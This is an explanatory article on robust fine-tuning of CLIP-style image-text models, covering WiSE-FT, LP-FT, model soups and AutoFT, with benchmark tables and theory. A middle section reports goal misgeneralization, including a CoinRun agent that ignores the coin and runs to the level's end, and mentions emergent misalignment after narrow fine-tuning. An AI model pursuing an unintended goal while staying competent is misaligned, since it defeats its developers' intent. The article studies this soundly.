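# How far robust fine-tuning results extend beyond image-text models and natural-image shifts

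## What robust fine-tuning is and where its main evidence comes from

Robust fine-tuning is a group of methods for adapting a pretrained machine-learning model to one task while keeping its ability to handle unfamiliar data. A pretrained model has already been trained on a large and varied collection of data. Fine-tuning continues that training on a smaller set of examples for the task, such as labelled photographs of animals. This usually raises accuracy on new examples from the same source as the smaller set, but often lowers it on examples from other sources. By 2021, several research groups had identified this loss as an open problem.

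A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was fine-tuned on and the data it is later used on. For example, a classifier fine-tuned on photographs of lemons might later be given a pencil drawing of a lemon. Reference accuracy is measured on test data from the same source as the fine-tuning data, and shifted accuracy is measured on test data that differs from the fine-tuning data. A robust fine-tuning method should keep or raise shifted accuracy without losing reference accuracy.

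Several robust fine-tuning methods work well for image-text models tested on natural-image shifts. Whether they would also work for a language model or a robot controller depends on why they work, which is much less settled.

### Image-text models and the zero-shot classifier

Most of this work uses CLIP, a model from OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, two networks that each turn their input into a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers). For each batch of N images and their N captions, training compares every image with every caption and adjusts both encoders so that the vectors of the N true pairs point in similar directions and those of the N² − N false pairs do not. This method, called contrastive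 training, needs no fixed list of categories.

Because of that, one can build a classifier from class names alone. To classify a photograph of a lemon, one writes a caption for every candidate class, such as "a photo of a lemon" and "a photo of an orange", passes the captions through the text encoder and the photograph through the image encoder, and picks the class whose caption vector is most similar to the image vector. This is called a zero-shot classifier because it works without any training on the task. The caption vectors, stacked side by side, have the same form as a classifier's final layer, so fine-tuning can start from them.

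Researchers usually fine-tune CLIP on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They use five other test sets to measure robustness to distribution shift. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs collected in the same way as the original test set. ImageNet-R contains renditions, such as paintings and sculptures, of 200 of the classes, and ImageNet Sketch contains sketches. ObjectNet shows objects in varied scenes and shares 113 classes with ImageNet. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that an older network, ResNet-50, misclassified.

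### Effective robustness

Raw scores on these test sets can mislead, because a better ImageNet classifier tends to do better on all of them. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two imaginary models. The first scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and the second scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores one point higher on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops 14 points between the two tests, while the first model's drops only 5.

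To separate robustness from general accuracy, they tested 204 ImageNet models. Among these were 78 ordinary ones, trained on ImageNet with no special measures for robustness. For the ordinary models, shifted accuracy followed reference accuracy closely, along a straight line once both axes were on a logit scale (which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%). That line is the baseline β. For any reference accuracy it gives the shifted accuracy to expect of an ordinary model. Effective robustness is whatever a model achieves beyond it:

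effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(reference accuracy)

Suppose the line predicts 65% shifted accuracy for a model with 80% standard accuracy, and 76% for a model with 90%. If the models actually score 75% and 76% on the shifted data, the first has an effective robustness of 10 points and the second has zero. Taori and colleagues point out that a method can raise effective robustness while lowering both standard and shifted accuracy. They therefore also ask for relative robustness, which is the gain in shifted accuracy over the same model without the method.

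Few models in their collection had much of either. Zero-shot CLIP, released a year later, was the exception. Radford and colleagues found that it closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under shift. When they then trained a new final layer on ImageNet using CLIP's features, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy over seven shifts fell slightly. Accuracy clearly improved only on ImageNetV2, the near copy of ImageNet, and it dropped by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R.

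### WiSE-FT

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed the remedy to which later work keeps returning. WiSE-FT, short for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning, has two steps. First, fine-tune the model in the ordinary way, starting from the zero-shot classifier. Call the weights before this step θ₀ and the weights after it θ₁. Second, mix the two sets, weight by weight:

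θ(α) = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

The mixing coefficient α sets how much the fine-tuned weights count in the mixture, from 0 (the pretrained model) to 1 (the fine-tuned model). At 0.5, every weight is halfway between its pretrained and fine-tuned values. The mixture is a single network of the original size, so it takes no more compute to run, and trying a different α requires no further training.

The main result concerns a large CLIP model, ViT-L/14@336px. Accuracies are in per cent.

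| Test set | Before fine-tuning (α = 0) | After fine-tuning (α = 1) | WiSE-FT (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (reference) | 76.6 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 65.4 | 79.9 |
| Average of the five shifts | 73.4 | 68.6 | 76.9 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raises accuracy by 9.6 points on ImageNet but lowers average accuracy under shift by 4.8 points, with the largest drop, 12.3 points, on ImageNet-A. The halfway mixture is 0.6 points more accurate than the fine-tuned model on ImageNet. Under shift, its average accuracy is 8.3 points above the fine-tuned model's and 3.5 points above that of the original model, which was not trained on ImageNet labels. The mixture therefore does better than the average of the two models' scores, which is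 81.4 on ImageNet and 71.0 under shift.

Averaging the weights of two networks that started from separate random weights typically gives a classifier no better than chance. Wortsman and colleagues connect their weight-mixing result to linear mode connectivity, which means that models on the straight line between two sets of weights are at least as accurate as a linear interpolation between the endpoints' accuracies. Earlier researchers had found this property in networks that share part of their training history. Wortsman and colleagues leave open why it should hold between CLIP and its fine-tuned version, under shift as well as on ImageNet.

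They also found ordinary fine-tuning to be erratic. With a smaller CLIP model, two learning rates gave results only 0.3 points apart on ImageNet, but accuracy under distribution shift differed by as much as 8 points. ImageNet accuracy alone would therefore have given little indication of which run was more robust.

Mixing in the pretrained model makes sense only if that model can already do the task, so Wortsman and colleagues restrict the method to models capable of zero-shot inference. Their experiments cover only image classification, though they report gains on six further image shifts and with several pretrained models besides CLIP.

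### The other methods

According to *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022), fine-tuning with a randomly initialised final layer forces large changes in the features of the training examples. The features of unfamiliar inputs change less, so the final layer ends up fitting the training examples but not the unfamiliar inputs. LP-FT therefore first trains only a new final layer on frozen features (linear probing), then fine-tunes the whole model. Averaged over ten shifts, LP-FT beat full fine-tuning by about 1 point on reference data and 10 points on shifted data.

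Contrastive fine-tuning, or FLYP, keeps CLIP's pretraining objective. In *Finetune like you pretrain*, Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022) turn each class label into a caption and train both encoders to match images with captions. Results got worse when they switched to the standard classification loss while still updating both encoders, and they could not fully explain why.

Proximity penalties add a term to the training loss that grows as the model moves away from its pretrained state. L2-SP, from *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018), measures the distance between weights, while LDIFS, from *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (2023), uses the distance between internal features. Other penalties compare outputs, for instance using the KL divergence, which measures how much two models' output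 probabilities differ.

Model soups average the weights of several models fine-tuned separately from the same pretrained model. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a small CLIP model 72 times with different settings. The best single model reached 80.4% on ImageNet and 47.8% under distribution shift. A "greedy" soup, which adds a model only if accuracy on held-out data does not fall, reached 81.0% and 50.8%. The average does not include the pretrained weights, so a soup needs no zero-shot classifier.

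Goyal and colleagues compared most of these methods on one model, CLIP ViT-B/16, each with and without WiSE-FT-style mixing. They chose the mixing coefficient α by accuracy on held-out ImageNet data, without using the shifted sets.

| Method | ImageNet | Five shifts | ImageNet, with mixing | Five shifts, with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 58.7 | 68.3 | 58.7 |
| Linear probing | 79.9 | 57.2 | 80.0 | 58.3 |
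| Full fine-tuning | 81.4 | 54.8 | 82.5 | 61.3 |
| L2-SP | 81.6 | 57.9 | 82.2 | 58.9 |
| LP-FT | 81.8 | 60.5 | 82.1 | 61.8 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 60.2 | 82.9 | 63.2 |

Mixing alone improves full fine-tuning by 6.5 points under shift, more than any change to the training procedure does. With mixing, full fine-tuning, LP-FT and FLYP score within two points of one another. L2-SP gains only one point from mixing and still scores below full fine-tuning with mixing. In this comparison, keeping the weights near their pretrained values during training worked less well than averaging them with those values afterwards.

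The evidence for robust fine-tuning has stayed narrow. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models*, observed that existing methods had targeted only classification, and extended the tests to retrieval and image segmentation, still with CLIP. *FRAMES-VQA* (2025), a benchmark for answering questions about images, lists ImageNet with its variants and DomainNet (the same objects in photographs, sketches and other styles) as the common tests of robustness. New methods are still tested in much the same way. *TRACER* (Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) penalises distance from a running average of the model's own training history, and is tested on CLIP with ImageNet and its shifts. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) reweights a single fine-tuned CLIP model, and is tested on ImageNet-style accuracy and five shifts.

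One recent CLIP study, *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026), looked inside the model. It compared image representations before and after fine-tuning on a similarity scale where 1 means the same geometry. Similarity fell to 0.40 with ordinary fine-tuning but was 0.83 with WiSE-FT. The study also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a representation into many separate features, to count how many of the pretrained model's features survived. Ordinary fine-tuning kept 19%, WiSE-FT 43%, and a penalty on changes to the representation 67%. The count is rough because the autoencoder learned its features from the pretrained model and describes the WiSE-FT model badly. Still, by this measure WiSE-FT changed more than half of the features, which is some evidence against the idea that it works by leaving the pretrained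 model's abilities intact.

### Why the methods interest people worried about goals

AI safety researchers are interested in these methods largely because of a failure called goal misgeneralization, in which a model stays competent under distribution shift but pursues an unintended goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced this failure in a video game called CoinRun, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

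Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, widened the definition to cover any learning system that has the abilities needed for the intended goal but whose behavior fits a different one. In one of their cases, they gave the language model Gopher ten example dialogues about evaluating arithmetic expressions, each with exactly two unknown values for the model to ask about. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering.

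Fine-tuning is relevant because of what causes this problem. According to Shah and colleagues, two versions of a model can do equally well on the training data but behave differently elsewhere, and which one training finds depends on the model's built-in tendencies and on chance. The CLIP runs that nearly tied on ImageNet but performed differently under shift are a mild case of this. Robust fine-tuning favours solutions near the pretrained model. If broad pretraining has already given a model a usable idea of what its developers mean, staying close might keep fine-tuning from replacing that idea with a shortcut. Researchers have begun to try this directly in language models. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) applies a KL penalty and LDIFS to prevent the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow task.

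ImageNet results give this hope little support, because accuracy tests do not measure goals. A classifier that mislabels a sketch of a lemon may have failed to make out the drawing, or it may have learned that lemons are yellow and glossy, and the score is the same either way. Langosco and colleagues make a similar point about supervised learning in general, where failures of capability and of goal are hard to tell apart. They used reinforcement learning (training by reward) because it let them watch an agent reach the end of the level and miss the coin. A good score can be just as ambiguous, since the agent could have passed with the wrong goal if they had changed only the scenery and left the coin at the right-hand end.

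Better generalization might even make a system with the wrong goals more effective. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that scores those results. Better predictions should reduce incompetent behaviour in new situations, but if the scoring is biased, they also help the system pursue the wrong outcome. Gains in accuracy under distribution shift are evidence about competence, and using them as evidence about goals requires a further argument.

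### Two readings of the gains

Radford and colleagues found that training CLIP on ImageNet did not improve its performance under distribution shift. They asked whether this was specific to CLIP, ImageNet and the shifts they had studied, or a more general phenomenon, but had no confident answer. The same question applies to the robust fine-tuning methods meant to remedy the problem, whose success could also be specific to those settings or more general.

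On the first reading, the methods preserve pretrained abilities in general. Pretraining gives a model broad competence, narrow fine-tuning damages it, and anything that limits the damage will help. This explanation does not depend on captions or ImageNet, so the gains should also appear in models pretrained on images alone or on text. They should extend to tasks for which no zero-shot classifier exists, such as predicting a number or choosing a robot's next movement, and to shifts that the pretraining data did not cover.

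On the second reading, the gains are specific to one family of models. Before fine-tuning, CLIP already has a working ImageNet classifier that scores 73.4% on the five shifts, and its 400 million web images very probably include many sketches and paintings. Mixing its original weights back in therefore adds a good solution to the problem being tested. θ₀ has no such solution to contribute in a model without a zero-shot classifier, and the pretrained features may have no advantage worth protecting if the pretraining data did not cover the shifted images. Kumar and colleagues make a similar assumption in their theory, that the pretrained features suit both the reference and the shifted data, and they suggest pretraining on data that covers both as one way to get such features. On this reading, the gains should shrink or vanish as models and tests become less like CLIP and its usual benchmarks.

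The claim that robust fine-tuning preserves robustness in general is hardest to defend for shifts that pretraining did not cover. No method can preserve robustness that the pretrained model never had, so the claim is conditional on pretraining having supplied it. Applying the claim therefore requires knowing beforehand which shifts the pretrained model is robust to.

The methods may also fare differently outside image-text models. WiSE-FT needs a pretrained model that can already do the task, whereas LP-FT, the penalties and soups do not, so they could still work where WiSE-FT fails. Wortsman and colleagues found that a soup's accuracy tracks that of an ordinary ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models, at least for small and moderate learning rates. If a soup helps in a new domain, the gain may therefore be due mostly to combining several models rather than to preservation.

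Results disagree even among image tests with CLIP. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) reports that a half-and-half mixture improved every baseline on DomainNet, where zero-shot CLIP is strong, but gave no benefit on iWildCam, a set of wildlife-camera photographs where zero-shot CLIP is weak, as expected under the family-specific reading. However, Wortsman and colleagues had measured a 6.2-point gain under shift on iWildCam using the same mixing coefficient, with a zero-shot model that scored below 30%.

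## What the theory assumes about a model

A theory of when robust fine-tuning works would make disagreements like the one over iWildCam easier to settle. Existing theoretical work consists of proofs and calculations for simplified models. Each result depends on conditions that a new model may not meet, though researchers can check some of these conditions in advance.

### Mixing a linear final layer

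WiSE-FT is easiest to analyse when fine-tuning changes only the final layer. The encoder stays frozen and turns an image x into a feature vector g(x). The final layer multiplies this vector by a matrix of weights W, which gives a score for each class. If W₀ is the zero-shot classifier and W₁ is the fine-tuned final layer, then

g(x)ᵀ[(1 − α)W₀ + αW₁] = (1 − α) · g(x)ᵀW₀ + α · g(x)ᵀW₁

The left side is the output of the mixed model, and the right side is a weighted average of the two models' outputs. Mixing the weights is therefore the same as ensembling the two models. Mixing only the final layer still improves accuracy. With the large CLIP model, Wortsman and colleagues report average accuracy under shift of 73.4% for the zero-shot classifier, 72.6% for the fine-tuned final layer and 75.9% for an equal mixture. Mixing the whole network gave 76.9%, only one point more.

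Averaging two models' outputs helps only if the models make different mistakes. When both give their highest score to the same wrong class, so does the average. Wortsman and colleagues found images on which the two models disagreed and one was right, both on ImageNet and under shift. When the models disagree, the average usually follows the more confident one, because its scores are further apart. On the ImageNet shifts other than ImageNetV2, the average followed the zero-shot model more often than the fine-tuned final layer, and on ImageNet it did the reverse. It therefore tended to follow whichever model suited the data.

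Averaging two models' scores can also give the right answer when both models are wrong. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two classifiers for dogs, cows and camels. Both use the animal's shape, but one also relies on the background and the other on the fur. In the training data, cows stand on grass and camels have brown fur. Given a brown dog on grass, the first classifier scores dog, cow and camel at 0.4, 0.6 and 0, and the second scores them at 0.4, 0 and 0.6. The first therefore predicts cow and the second predicts camel, but the average scores are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the combined prediction is dog.

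Lin and colleagues found that WiSE-FT correctly classifies many images that both the pretrained and the fine-tuned CLIP models get wrong. This is evidence against the idea that WiSE-FT works only by preserving what the pretrained model could already do.

They also built a digit-recognition task with 32 coloured patches in each image. Every patch matched the label in training but was unreliable in testing. At the mildest shift, two separately trained networks scored 71.1% and 71.8%, and averaging their outputs gave 78.6%. In a version with only one colour cue, both networks learned it and averaging helped little.

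The two models also need to be similarly confident. After full fine-tuning, CLIP's average confidence on ImageNet-A was above 70% but its accuracy was 37%, so its errors carried too much weight in the mixture. Lin and colleagues added two standard training techniques that reduce overconfidence, and WiSE-FT's average accuracy under shift rose from 63.0% to 64.9%.

### Mixing whole networks

The equality above fails once fine-tuning changes several layers, because each layer's output passes through non-linear functions and then the next layer. Two networks can also compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, in which case averaging their weights position by position combines unrelated units.

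Linear mode connectivity is the name for cases where averaging works anyway. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, defined it through an error barrier. For two sets of weights W₁ and W₂, with E(W) as the error of a network with weights W,

barrier = highest value of E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) for α from 0 to 1, minus the mean of E(W₁) and E(W₂)

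Two networks are linearly connected if the barrier between them is about zero, which Frankle and colleagues defined as below 2 percentage points. They trained two copies of a network from the same random weights, showing each copy the images in a different random order. For all but the smallest network, error along the straight line between the two copies' weights rose to the level of random guessing. The barrier disappeared when the copies shared an early part of their training. Sharing the first 3% was enough for a small network on CIFAR-10, while ResNet-50 on ImageNet needed 20%.

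Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights share a much longer start. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet on chest X-rays and on parts of DomainNet. They found no barrier between two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, but clear barriers between two trained from the same random weights. The weights of the fine-tuned pairs were also closer together, with a distance of 193 on DomainNet photographs, compared with 815 for the pairs with a random start.

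Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) argue in *WARM* that this happens because shared pretraining limits how far the runs can diverge. Their paper covers averaging reward models, which learn from preference judgements to score another model's outputs. Both they and Wortsman and colleagues present connectivity as an observation. Theorists have worked on deriving it in papers such as *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) and *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026), but the evidence for CLIP and its fine-tuned versions consists of measured accuracies.

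Shared pretraining does not always produce a good path. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found large barriers between some text classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. Mixing can also fail with CLIP. Abdollahpoorrostam (2024), in *In Search of the Successful Interpolation*, mixed each of nine fine-tuned versions of CLIP with the original zero-shot model, and for some of them no mixing coefficient improved on the original's accuracy on ImageNet-A. Abdollahpoorrostam calls the question of when mixing succeeds unresolved.

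Connectivity is also a weak guarantee. It implies only that a mixture does at least as well as the average of its endpoints, but the half-and-half mixture of the large CLIP model beat that average by 5.9 points under shift. The obvious possible explanation for the extra points is that the endpoints make different mistakes. However, Neyshabur and colleagues found that networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights make similar mistakes. Starting from the same weights therefore makes models safe to average but also reduces the benefit of averaging them. This matters most for model soups, which combine several fine-tuned models. WiSE-FT combines a fine-tuned model with its pretrained starting point, and those two may differ more.

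### What LP-FT needs from pretraining

Kumar and colleagues analysed LP-FT, which trains the final layer first, in a network with two linear layers. The network predicts

y = vᵀBx

The input x is a list of d numbers. The matrix B turns it into a shorter list of k features, and the final layer v combines those features into one prediction. Kumar and colleagues assume that some ideal pair, B* and v*, gives the correct answer for both reference and shifted inputs.

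Their result also assumes that the pretrained features are good, meaning that the pretrained matrix B₀ is within a small distance ε of B*, up to rotation. Finally, it assumes that the shift is large, meaning that shifted inputs vary in directions in which the training examples do not.

A case with two inputs shows why fine-tuning then goes wrong. Suppose the correct answer is x₁ + x₂ and pretraining has produced that feature, but x₂ is zero in every training example. The model predicts v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where b₁ and b₂ both start at 1.

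- Linear probing leaves b₁ and b₂ alone and finds v = 1, which is correct for all inputs.
- Full fine-tuning from v = 0 changes v and b₁ together. It never changes b₂, because x₂ is always zero. With very small training steps, v² − b₁² keeps its initial value of −1, and training stops when v · b₁ = 1. The solution is v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27. The model now fits the training data perfectly, but it counts x₂ at only 0.79 of its proper value.
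- LP-FT begins full fine-tuning with v = 1. The training error is already zero, so nothing moves and the model stays correct.

For the general case, Kumar and colleagues proved a lower bound on the error of full fine-tuning under shift. Apart from special alignments between the data and the features, it has the form

√(error under shift) ≥ c · (A − ε)

where c depends on how widely the shifted data vary, and A grows with the mismatch between the initial final layer and v*. The bound holds at every moment of training, so stopping early does not avoid the problem. They also proved that as ε approaches zero, the error of linear probing under shift becomes negligible compared with that of full fine-tuning. If the features are perfect, LP-FT has no error under shift, while fine-tuning from a random final layer always has some.

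The result is strong for full fine-tuning but weaker for LP-FT. If the features are perfect, linear probing alone already has zero error, so the proof gives no reason to fine-tune afterward. Kumar and colleagues could not prove an upper limit on LP-FT's error when the features are imperfect, and the evidence for the method in that case is experimental.

The bound is also uninformative if the features are poor, because A − ε is then negative. Full fine-tuning may be the better choice in that case, and it beat linear probing under shift when Kumar and colleagues switched to a weaker pretrained model. *Features are fate* (2024) reaches a related conclusion in another simplified setting, where the error of a new final layer on frozen features depends on how much the pretraining task overlaps with the new one. If they overlap too little, pretraining does harm.

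The theorem also doesn't explain part of CLIP's behaviour. In the theorem, accuracy under shift falls because the final layer is badly matched at the start of fine-tuning. But in the WiSE-FT experiments, it fell even though fine-tuning started from the zero-shot classifier, which was already fairly accurate.

### Which features survive averaging

Several models fine-tuned on the same data each learn somewhat different features. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues used a simplified theoretical model, adapted from Lin and colleagues, to calculate how much each feature counts after averaging the models.

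The label y is +1 or −1, and each input contains several unrelated features that all indicate the label in training. A training run learns feature j with probability p, and f is 1 if the run learns it and 0 if not. The network's first layer passes the feature on only if f = 1. The second layer gives weight only to features that the first passes on, so its weight for feature j is also f. The feature therefore contributes f × f × y times its strength to the score.

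Now take a large number of runs.

- Averaging the outputs means averaging f × f. Since f is either 0 or 1, f × f equals f, and its average is p.
- Averaging the weights means averaging each layer separately and then multiplying. Each layer's average is p, so the feature counts for p × p, or p².

If 90% of runs learn one feature, 20% learn another, and the two are equally strong, averaging outputs makes the first count 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times as much as the second. Averaging weights raises the ratio to 0.81/0.04, or about 20. The ratio is smaller with fewer runs. If a fraction p of runs learn a feature, its expected weight after averaging M runs is p² + p(1 − p)/M, so with six runs the ratio is about 12. The ratio is larger with more layers, because the p² term becomes p^L in a network with L layers.

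Suppressing rare features would be useful if they were mostly noise. When some training labels are wrong, for example, each run may memorise the errors in its own way, and averaging the weights should suppress what only a few runs have memorised. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues deliberately swapped a quarter of the labels and found that averaging reduced this memorisation.

The calculation makes many simplifications. It treats features as unrelated and either fully learned or absent, omits non-linear functions, and assumes that a feature occupies the same place in every network. Connectivity between real networks would have to provide roughly this last property.

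### When the common feature is the wrong one

The calculation favours whichever features most runs learn, whether or not the developers intended them. Suppose 95% of runs learn an unintended feature, such as the length of a summary, and 60% learn the intended one, such as its accuracy. Averaging outputs gives the unintended feature an advantage of 0.95/0.6, or about 1.6. Averaging weights raises this to 0.95²/0.6², or about 2.5.

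That can change the model's prediction. For example, two intended features, each with p = 0.6, might point one way on an input while an equally strong unintended feature points the other way. The intended features have the larger total when outputs are averaged (1.2 to 0.95), but the smaller total when weights are averaged (0.72 to 0.90).

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues compare weight averaging to methods that look for features which predict the label in many environments, on the grounds that such features are more likely to be causes. The comparison is weak in one respect, because runs that share a training set are not different environments. If the people who judged the summaries preferred long ones throughout, every run is trained on that preference and may learn it. The same problem arises in CoinRun, where the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level. Agents trained separately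 on those levels would probably nearly all learn to run to the right, and averaging them would not reveal the mistake.

A separate analysis arrives at the same limit. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, split the expected squared error of an average of M models into four parts:

error = bias² + variance/M + covariance · (M − 1)/M + a term that grows with the distance between the weights

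Bias is the error of the average prediction over all possible runs. Variance measures how much individual runs scatter around that average, and covariance measures how much they deviate from it together. Averaging more models reduces the variance but does not change the bias.

The theory links variance to shifts that bring unfamiliar kinds of input, such as drawings after training on photographs, and links higher bias to shifts that change the relation between inputs and labels. Weight averaging failed on ColoredMNIST, an example of the second kind, in which a digit's colour predicts the label in training and the opposite label in testing. The five ImageNet shifts mostly change how objects look and not what the labels mean, so success on them is little evidence about shifts where a cue like colour no longer predicts the label as it did in training.

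### Conditions to check in a new model

Four conditions follow from these arguments. WiSE-FT needs all four, and the other methods need only one or two.

| Condition | Methods that need it | How it can fail outside image-text models |
|---|---|---|
| Good features: pretraining supplies features that work on both reference and shifted data | LP-FT, WiSE-FT and proximity penalties | Pretraining did not cover the task or the shift |
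| A connected path: accuracy stays high between the sets of weights | WiSE-FT and model soups | Fine-tuning leads to separate solutions, as in some text classifiers |
| Different mistakes: the models do not share the same errors | WiSE-FT and model soups | All the models rely on the same shortcut |
| A usable starting model: the pretrained model can already attempt the task | WiSE-FT | The task needs a new final layer, for example to predict a number or a reward |

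WiSE-FT requires a starting model that is usable before fine-tuning, and this is the assumption that ties it most closely to CLIP. A language model that can already write answers may meet this requirement, but a reward model cannot score anything until training gives it a final scoring layer. Wortsman and colleagues' gains on iWildCam suggest that the starting model need not be strong.

A connected path is the easiest condition to test, because measuring accuracy at a few mixing coefficients requires no further training. Good features and different mistakes are harder to establish without examples of the shift. The condition that mistakes differ can also fail in any family of models, including CLIP, because any model can learn a shortcut that is present in its fine-tuning data.

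## The same image-text models on other kinds of shift

If the gains from robust fine-tuning depend on ImageNet and its variants, they should shrink when researchers keep CLIP but change the task and the test data. Several groups have tried this with satellite images, wildlife photographs and tissue samples, and one has tested a related model on answering questions about pictures. The pretrained model does badly on several of these tasks before fine-tuning, so they are a harder test for methods that rely on it.

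### Six further shifts for WiSE-FT

Wortsman and colleagues tested WiSE-FT on six shifts besides the five derived from ImageNet:

- FMoW contains satellite images, and the test images come from other places and times. The score under shift is accuracy in the worst region.
- iWildCam's test images come from wildlife cameras in new locations. The score is macro F1, which gives rare species as much weight as common ones.
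- CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are new test sets that reproduce CIFAR-10, a popular collection of small images in ten classes.
- ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust contain video frames, and the shift comes from changes over time.

The table gives scores under shift, in per cent.

| Test set | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | WiSE-FT (α = 0.5) | Gain over ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
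| FMoW | 23.8 | 46.0 | 49.5 | 3.5 |
| iWildCam | 15.5 | 39.9 | 46.1 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 92.5 | 95.9 | 97.6 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 95.9 | 86.5 | 95.5 | 9.0 |
| YTBB-Robust | 95.8 | 66.5 | 89.7 | 23.2 |

The two largest gains, on the video sets, are less impressive than they look. For these sets Wortsman and colleagues trained only the final layer. On YTBB-Robust this training lowered the score by 29.3 points and mixing recovered 23.2, leaving the mixture 6.1 points worse than the model before fine-tuning. Even the best mixing coefficient, chosen with hindsight, beat the original model by only 0.2 points.

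FMoW and iWildCam are more informative because the zero-shot model had little accuracy to restore, yet mixing it back in still helped. It scored below 30% on both datasets, on reference data as well as under shift, and ordinary fine-tuning improved it greatly. The mixture beat the average of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models by 14.6 points on FMoW and 18.4 on iWildCam, compared with 5.9 on the ImageNet shifts. On FMoW, the reference score fell by 0.3 points, so the gain was specific to the shifted data. The reference score rose by 3.7 points on iWildCam, so part of the gain there may reflect a classifier that is better overall.

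These two results count against the simplest family-specific explanation, that WiSE-FT helps because CLIP already has a good classifier for the task. They don't rule out that WiSE-FT helps because CLIP has useful features for the task, even when its zero-shot classifier uses them poorly.

### AutoFT

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *AutoFT*, argue that the best way to balance pretrained knowledge against new data varies from task to task. AutoFT therefore searches for a training loss that suits the task. The loss is a weighted sum of nine terms:

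L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w₉L₉

The terms include the standard classification loss, the contrastive loss that FLYP uses, and two penalties on distance from the pretrained weights. The search has four steps:

1. Choose a set of weights w₁ to w₉, along with a learning rate, a weight decay and a random seed.
2. Fine-tune CLIP briefly with these settings, for only 10 training steps on FMoW and iWildCam.
3. Score the result on a small labelled validation set that differs from the fine-tuning data.
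4. After 500 trials, fine-tune CLIP in full with the best settings.

For FMoW and iWildCam, which are both part of the WILDS benchmark, the validation set has 1,000 examples from the benchmark's shifted validation data. The final test uses other shifted data, which is not used in the search.

Choi and colleagues compared AutoFT with earlier methods on CLIP ViT-B/16. All scores in the table were measured under distribution shift. For the column with mixing, they chose α by performance on held-out reference data.

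| Method | Five ImageNet shifts | FMoW | iWildCam | iWildCam, with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 58.7 | 18.7 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Linear probing | 57.2 | 30.5 | 31.1 | 31.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 54.8 | 39.2 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| L2-SP | 57.9 | 39.4 | 35.3 | 35.3 |
| LP-FT | 60.5 | 40.4 | 34.7 | 35.7 |
| FLYP | 60.2 | 41.3 | 35.6 | 37.1 |
| AutoFT | 61.5 | 42.3 | 38.3 | 39.3 |

Without mixing, AutoFT beat full fine-tuning by 3.1 points on FMoW and 3.3 on iWildCam. With mixing, its lead on iWildCam was 4.3 points. With mixing and a larger CLIP model, it scored 51.8 on FMoW and 52.0 on iWildCam, 1.5 and 6.0 points above the previous best results.

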